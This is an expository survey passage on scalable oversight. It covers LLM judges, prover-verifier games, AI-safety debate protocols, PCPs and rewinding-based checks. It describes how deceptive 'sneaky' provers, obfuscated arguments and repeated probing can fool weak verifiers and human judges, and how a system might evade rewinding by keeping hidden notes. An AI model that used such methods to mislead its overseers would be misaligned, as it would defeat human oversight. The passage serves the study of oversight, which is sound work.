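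Stechly and colleagues concluded that the usual argument from complexity theory, that checking should be easier than solving, may be irrelevant to language models if they mainly retrieve approximate matches to their training data. This was a reasonable reading of GPT-4's results, but they come from a single model released in 2023 and may not hold for later ones.

If a language model can run code, it can check colourings and plans more reliably that way than by reading them. For a colouring, it can write a loop that compares the colours at the two ends of each edge.

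### Errors by stronger models

Most solutions that people want checked have no exact program to check them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a model's verdict reliable in such cases, using questions whose answers the researchers knew but the models did not. They gave 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning to GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, to measure the model's ability and the problem's difficulty. Each model then judged up to eight solutions per problem from every model, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions where possible, and wrote out its reasoning before giving each verdict.

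Models accepted correct solutions more often on easier problems, but their ability to spot wrong solutions showed no clear trend with difficulty. One explanation that Zhou and colleagues investigated is that the judge tries to solve the problem itself, makes a mistake, and rejects a correct solution that disagrees with its own. Such a judge repeats the work that using the solution as a certificate was supposed to save. Models that reason at greater length benefited from doing so, but they too accepted correct solutions more often on easier problems.

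Whether judges caught an error depended more on the strength of the model that wrote the solution. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but judges were much less likely to notice them.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects an overseer. A judge reviews solutions from a weak solver and a strong one, and accepts 90 per cent of the correct solutions from either solver. The weak solver is right half the time, and the judge catches 80 per cent of its errors. The strong solver is right 80 per cent of the time, but the judge catches only 40 per cent of its errors. Out of every 100 solutions from each solver, the judge accepts 45 correct and 10 wrong ones from the weak solver, and 72 correct and 12 wrong ones from the strong solver. The judge therefore accepts more wrong solutions from the strong solver, even though that solver makes fewer than half as many errors.

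In this example, 82 per cent of the weak solver's accepted solutions are correct, compared with 86 per cent of the strong solver's, so the gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 4. Zhou and colleagues observed a similar effect with two of Google's Gemma models, with 9 billion and 27 billion weights. When GPT-4o filtered the models' answers, the difference in accuracy between them shrank by 75.7 per cent.

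A judge's own ability to solve problems predicted its reliability, but not equally well at every level of difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with that ability. On easy problems, additional ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only above a certain threshold. GPT-4o was no more useful as a filter than Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, when the solver was strong or the problems were very easy or very hard, because neither model helped much in those conditions.

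Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct. This makes large experiments possible, but a judge who rejects a right answer because of a faulty argument counts as mistaken. The same judgment would be right for a proof, which is correct only if its argument is sound.

### Training a solver to be easy to check

Developers can also train the stronger model to write solutions that the judge can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems and GPT-4-family models. In their main experiment, the judge, or verifier, had about a thousandth of the training computation of the solver, or prover.

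Training took place in rounds. The verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using the known final answers. The prover then trained in two roles. In both, it earned rewards for solutions that the verifier rated convincing, but these had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. The next round began with a new verifier, trained on a mixture that included the prover's latest solutions.

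One sneaky solution from a late round was for a problem about two flatmates who need paint for 1,150 square feet of wall. A gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. Dividing 1,150 by 400 gives 2.875, so they need three gallons and pay $75 each. The sneaky solution gave the quotient as 3.25, then correctly rounded it up to four gallons and calculated a share of $100 each. Solutions from early rounds often contained several obvious mistakes or made no sense.

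Kirchner and colleagues also asked 75 people to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each solution. They excluded four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgments. When the prover was trained only to get right answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. When it was trained against the small verifier, people became faster and more accurate from one round to the next. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from mathematics written by people, even though the trained prover solved far more problems.

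With this method, the prover still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest that developers might reduce it by letting one model solve the problem however works best and training another to turn the result into a readable solution.

The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's training computation, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive phrases. A verifier with as much computation as the prover didn't become harder to fool over successive rounds, perhaps because the prover could anticipate its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues note that poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

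The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. An experiment on school mathematics can show that solutions have become easier to follow, but because people can do school mathematics themselves, it does not test the harder case for oversight, in which the judge could not have found the solution.

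### Does the complexity class predict success?

Complexity theory predicts when a model needs to write out its steps. For example, two checks might each take 1,000 operations. One compares the ends of 1,000 edges, each independently of the others. The other evaluates a chain of 1,000 gates, each of which needs the previous gate's output. Both take linear time, but a transformer can make all the comparisons in the same few layers, whereas evaluating the gates one after another takes more layers than it has. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 2023 study by Nouha Dziri and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy fell as the longest chain of dependent steps grew. The length of that chain depends on the particular calculation and can't be determined from the exponent in a worst-case running time.

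Polynomial-time checkability explains little of the other differences. All the tasks in Stechly and colleagues' experiment have polynomial-time checks, but GPT-4's rate of rejecting correct solutions ranged from 15.5 to 97.1 per cent. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the same judge could catch fewer errors on the same problem because a stronger model had written the solution. The familiarity of the wording, the judge's ability and the subtlety of the errors all predicted the judge's performance better than asymptotic running time did.

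Length probably matters as well, since every additional step is another chance to make a mistake. Sarrof and colleagues cite benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 in which models that wrote plans lost track of the state of the world, especially when the plans were long. The effect of length alone on a judge is less clear, because longer solutions usually belong to harder problems and Zhou and colleagues didn't vary length separately. A clean test would give the judge short and long solutions to the same problem, with the same error in each.

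A language model, unlike the verifier in the definition of NP, becomes less reliable when someone tries hard to fool it. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting each false solution, independently of the others. Someone who can test 20 false solutions on a copy of the model then has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that it accepts.

Kirchner and colleagues tested their verifiers in a similar way, by training new provers to fool them. Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to fool. Verifiers trained with a thousandth of the prover's computation remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth round. When verifiers had a hundredth, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against those from after the initial round, though a longer or different attack might have.

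## Can an oversight protocol make do with a few human judgments?

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways people can supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't do, or even check, on their own. Some of this research puts a person in the role of the verifier from complexity theory. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in front of a human judge, with a reward for whichever one the judge declares the winner. To work out how much such a judge could supervise, they replaced the person with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm.

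### The polynomial-time person

Suppose the two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice names a destination, and Bob may name a better one. If the judge can compare any two destinations, Alice wins only by naming the best one, and the judge makes one comparison however many destinations there are. Further turns allow objections. For example, Bob proposes Bali, Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks.

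With two turns, Alice can win on question q exactly when there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge's algorithm H(q, x, y) decides in her favor. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". The table matches the classes of problems to the work the person does.

| What the person does | Training method | Class |
|---|---|---|
| demonstrates the task | imitation | P |
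| judges an answer | learning from human feedback | NP |
| judges a criticism of an answer | debate with two turns | Σ₂P |
| judges the end of a long debate | debate with polynomially many turns | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. It contains NP and Σ₂P. Irving and colleagues concluded that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge before whom the debater with the right answer can always win. In theory, then, only the systems' capacity and the training itself limit what people can train AI systems to do, even when the judge is weak.

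Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used the same analogy in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* to argue that models should help people by writing criticisms. In their experiments, people who saw a model's criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries. But the ranking of the complexity classes didn't predict which method worked best. A simple two-turn debate, which scored each summary by the most helpful criticism a model could find, was worse at telling honest summaries from misleading ones than a model that predicted directly whether people would find fault. Saunders and colleagues caution that larger models or harder tasks might reverse this.

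The analogy leaves out several facts about people, many of which Irving and colleagues discuss. People tend to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. In a debate of a hundred statements, they may be able to follow only three at a time. The theorem still holds for a judge with this limit, but a person might make more mistakes.

People may also not understand the words. In one example, a dispute about a very long proof comes down to whether a certain "free functor" is unique. The debaters agree that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can see that the conclusion follows, but she might not notice if the meaning of a word changed subtly between two lines.

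The theorem also puts no limit on the exponent in the judge's running time. A judge who takes n³ steps qualifies, but at one step per second she would need about 32 years when n = 1,000. Researchers have since tried to reduce the judge's share of the computation.

### Encodings that spread an error

Checking a random sample of a long record usually misses a single false constraint. A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a certificate encoded so that every error spreads over much of the text. For example, a certificate with three bits a, b and c can be encoded as a table that records whether the sum of each of the eight subsets of these bits is even or odd. Changing c alters the four entries whose subsets contain it. In general, the tables of any two different certificates differ in exactly half their entries.

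The verifier treats the constraints in the same way. She writes them as equations and tests the sum of a random selection. If even one equation is violated, half of the possible sums come out wrong. Freivalds's test uses the same reasoning. She also has to check that the table is a genuine encoding, so she picks two subsets at random and looks up three entries, one for each subset and one for the set of bits that belong to exactly one of them. The third entry should be "even" exactly when the other two agree.

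This code is far too long to use, because a certificate of 1,000 bits has 2^1000 subsets. The PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s by Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others, shows that every problem in NP has encoded certificates of polynomial length that can be tested by reading three bits in random positions. Each test has a fixed chance of exposing a false claim. If that chance were one in ten, 132 tests would all miss a false claim less than one time in a million.

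The method fails when some of the steps are human judgments. Suppose an AI system drafts a contract with 10,000 clauses and claims that a certain lawyer would find each of them fair, but is wrong about one. Its list of 10,000 "fair" verdicts can be encoded correctly and violates no equation, because only the lawyer's opinion of that one clause contradicts it. To be reasonably sure of finding the false verdict, the judge has to ask the lawyer about nearly every clause. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the PCP theorem is false for computations that can consult a black box, such as the lawyer's judgment. A second system rewarded for finding faults could point to the unfair clause.

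### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Opponents can also narrow a dispute about a long calculation. Suppose Alice claims that a program answers "yes" after 10^9 steps, and Bob denies it. The judge asks Alice for the complete state of the machine halfway through. Bob says which half contains a mistake, the judge asks Alice for the state in the middle of that half, and they continue in the same way. Since 2^30 is slightly more than 10^9, about 30 rounds leave a single step, which the judge checks herself.

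A small example shows why a false claim fails. A computation starts with 1 and repeats one step eight times, doubling the number and taking the remainder after division by 11. The results are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7 and 3, but Alice claims the last is 6. She correctly gives the fourth result as 5, so Bob disputes the second half. She correctly gives the sixth as 9, so he disputes the last two steps. Whatever she gives as the seventh result, at least one of those steps will be wrong. If she says 7, doubling it gives 14, which leaves 3, not 6. If she says 3, the last step correctly gives 6, but the seventh is wrong, because doubling 9 gives 18, which leaves 7.

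Bisection reduces the checking to one step, but the judge may still have to read a lot. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, the judge confirms that every state Alice reports is well formed. If Alice reports 30 states of a million symbols each, a person reading twenty symbols a second would need more than 17 days to read them all.

The method also requires a program without randomness. Irving and colleagues note that if every step involved chance, a dishonest Alice could choose the random outcomes so that each step looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely.

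### A constant number of judgments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a shorter protocol, in which Alice writes out the whole computation and Bob points to one step. The judge reads only that step and the entries it depends on. To stop Alice from changing her story, the protocol uses cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other.

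The computation follows written instructions and may ask for human judgments, each a yes/no answer to a question of length l. If it takes T steps, an honest debater needs O(T log T) steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs O(l log T) steps, and the number of human judgments she asks for doesn't grow with T. The debate is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge do limited work. The same bound on human judgments holds when Alice has to propose a solution and defend it, provided that a computation of this kind could verify the solution in T steps. A contract with ten million clauses would therefore need no more human judgments than one with 10,000.

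This result assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately, that one of them argues for the right answer, and that a person with enough time could have checked the entire argument. It also treats the human judgments as correct by definition.

People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to judgments that vary at random. In their example, an AI system reviews studies of caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters and compares their answers with the prediction.

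The protocol uses O(K²) human judgments, where K measures how much the final answer can change when the probabilities of the individual judgments change slightly. If the final answer is just one rater's verdict, K is 1. If the final answer is "yes" only when 500 separate questions all get a "yes", and each nearly always does, K is about 500.

For a human judge, the constant matters more than the growth rate. With the constants printed in the paper and K = 1, the raters' answers must match the prediction to within 0.17 percentage points, and the judge collects about 20 million answers. At ten seconds each, this would take one rater about 28 working years, and with K = 500 it would take 250,000 times as long. The protocol guarantees only that the right side wins with a probability of at least 60 per cent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues weren't trying to minimise the constants, and their Lean formalization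 uses different ones. But estimating a proportion to within 0.17 percentage points would take tens of thousands of answers by any method.

### Counting the bits that a judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read to decide correctly. Suppose a Boolean circuit with s gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes the number of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, which has log₂ s bits, and then three more bits for that gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit with 10^9 gates, she reads 33 bits.

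The same method works on the judge's own calculation at the end of a longer debate. Alice writes out the calculation and Bob points to an error. So every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which the judge reads only O(log n) bits. The converse is also true if the judge may use extra information that depends only on the length of the input.

A judge must read at least log₂ n bits when the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input. If she reads q bits, choosing each position based on what she has read so far, she can reach fewer than 2^q positions across all possible debates. These must include every bit of the input, because changing a bit she can never reach could not affect her verdict. Even a judge who chooses positions at random and accepts a one-in-three chance of error must read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

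The paper concludes that an input of a million bits requires only "around 20 queries", however complex the problem. This is too optimistic, because 20 is the lower bound. The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit, and is 43 queries for n² gates and 103 for n⁵.

These numbers are small, but each query reads only one bit. Deciding whether a clause is fair is a different kind of work, and *Debate is efficient with your time* doesn't settle how many such judgments a debate would need. The paper also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the judge has little to do because Bob has already found the mistake.

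### Questioning one system and rewinding it

All these debates need at least one debater who argues for the right answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the judge question a single system that may be dishonest. If the system is an AI model running on a computer she controls, she can save its state and restore it later. She rewinds it in this way after each question, so it can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. It is then no better able to cheat than if it had written out a long encoded proof in advance and she had read a few random bits of it.

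She would still miss a single false verdict among 10,000. The method therefore covers only robust computations, whose result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human judgments change. If 6,000 of 10,000 customers liked a product, the claim "most customers liked it" would hold even if 999 of them changed their minds. To pass off a false result, the system has to misreport more than a fraction ε of the judgments, and a random sample will probably include one of these. With ε = 1 per cent, a sample of 300 misses them all only about 5 per cent of the time. She needs to make only O(1/ε) judgments, regardless of the length of the computation.

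The contract isn't robust, because one unfair clause makes the claim about it false. Debate can handle this case if one debater is honest, but rewinding a single system can't.

Guan and colleagues tested their method with a program in place of the human judge. The program came from an experiment by Irving and colleagues, where it had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When two opponents chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit, it chose the true digit 88.9 per cent of the time.

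The largest computation that Guan and colleagues checked made 67 million queries to this program, but the median check made only about 76. Checking the computation took an eighth as long as running it directly, though for computations with fewer than about seven million queries, checking took longer. They allowed a chance of error of only 2^(−40). Simple sampling would need about 2,760 queries to reach the same chance of error for a computation that tolerates just 1 per cent of wrong answers.

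The guarantee fails if the system can keep notes somewhere that the judge doesn't rewind. But it doesn't depend on cryptography, unlike the proof systems that companies use today. Guan and colleagues count this as an advantage partly because OpenAI and Anthropic claimed refutations of ETH on 26 October 2026. The independent review of these claims has no reported outcome. If the refutations are correct, another result that Guan and colleagues cite gives a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, a problem that much encryption relies on.

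### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob can point to a mistake only if he can find it. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater can exploit this, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the dishonest side produces a long, complicated argument to which the honest side has no short reply.

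For example, suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She argues that it has no divisor in the lower half of the range up to its square root and none in the upper half, and she is ready to split each half in the same way. Bob knows from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows how to factor such a number in a reasonable time, so he has to guess which half contains the divisor in each of about 1,000 rounds. He will almost certainly end up at a number that isn't a divisor, and the judge will side with Alice. Alice may not know the divisor either, so questioning her won't reveal it. Bob could present the fast test as his argument here, but many questions have no such shortcut.

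The 2023 theorems avoid the problem by assuming that an honest debater can redo the whole computation in polynomial time. Alice's argument about divisors wouldn't meet this assumption, because it covers exponentially many cases.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a more general reply, called prover–estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is, and doesn't have to say which is false. If Alice splits the range of divisors into 1,000 parts, Bob can give each part a 99.9 per cent probability of containing no divisor. To win, Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong, and she can't do this without knowing where the divisor is.

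This protection can also make it harder for an honest prover to convince the judge. If the number were prime, all 1,000 of Alice's claims would be true, but the judge could hardly distinguish a probability of 100 per cent from Bob's 99.9. The guarantee for honest provers therefore assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. A true claim that depends on a thousand indispensable steps may fail to convince the judge. Rewinding similarly works only for results that don't depend on a few judgments.

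### Arguments that nobody could read

The theorems about efficient debate concern computations that a person could check in full, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very powerful system might reach correct answers in polynomial time by a method that has no polynomial-length transcript a person could check.

A neural network's calculation is a kind of transcript, because it consists of multiplications and additions. Two debaters could use it to settle what the network's output is, and the judge would only have to check one multiplication. But she still wouldn't know whether a bridge that the network classifies as safe will stand. She would need an argument about loads and materials, which the network may not be able to produce.

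Saunders and colleagues found signs of such a gap when they compared how well models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well the same models could explain the flaws to people. Larger models improved at both, but they found no clear trend of explanation catching up. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into words. Similarly, most people can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph but would struggle to prove to a sceptic that a particular cat isn't a dog.

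### Judges who make mistakes

If a protocol relies on only one human judgment and the judge misreads the step that Bob points to, the dishonest side wins, however careful the rest of the debate was. People make mistakes even in short checks, so a realistic guarantee has to account for their error rate.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who questions one language model about a claim and carries out a series of checks. Each check that the claim passes adds evidence. She accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a fixed threshold, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out. Anyone applying the method must supply upper limits on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often a person carries it out incorrectly. Given these limits, the theorems bound the probability of ever accepting a false claim, whatever the language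 model does, and give a minimum probability of accepting a true one.

More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. Suppose each check catches a false claim half the time, as a round of Freivalds's test does, and the person gets 1 per cent of checks wrong. If the errors are independent, a false claim passes five checks about 3 per cent of the time and a true one about 95 per cent of the time.

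Suppose the claim is that a conference schedule meets all of its 500 requirements, and each check tests one of them at random. If the schedule violates one requirement, a reviewer who never made a mistake would still need almost 1,500 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. That is about three times as many checks as she would need to test every requirement once. With an error rate of 1 per cent, she would almost never accept a correct schedule after so many checks. Splitting a review into easy pieces therefore helps only if each piece has a good chance of exposing a false claim.

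Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with language models in both roles, so they did not measure how people would perform. They do cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument, which is how protocols with few queries are designed to work. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

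Experiments with complete debates have given mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer difficult questions about stories. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debates did improve accuracy on questions from the same collection. They attributed the difference to their longer debates and to their judges, who could ask questions but couldn't read the story at all.

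### Learning what the judge will accept

The theorems about debate show that a winning strategy exists for the honest side, but not that training will find it. Irving and colleagues describe one way training could go wrong. Both systems learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that the model must include learning. They doubt that even a very advanced AI system will solve the hardest instances of NP-hard problems, let alone of problems in PSPACE. They think its advantage over people is more likely to come from facts it has learned about the world that they haven't. In their model, the debaters face a series of questions and don't know in advance how the judge decides. They see her verdict after each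 debate but never learn the true answer. The measure of success is how many questions they answer incorrectly.

Competition, which protects the judge in the earlier theorems, can hinder learning. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that opposing debaters can't learn at all, but that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. But relying on cooperation for oversight means assuming that the systems share the goal of finding the truth. If they don't, the judge has no opponent to point out the false step.

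A judge's errors also do more damage during training than in a single debate. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown an answer after each attempt, its error rate can eventually fall to about the rate at which the answers it is shown are wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that this can fail for debate. For every constant d greater than 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of d·k mistakes if the judge gets k debates wrong. If d is 10, the hidden constant is 1, and the judge errs in 1 per cent of a million debates, the debaters give about 100,000 wrong answers, an error rate of 10 per cent.
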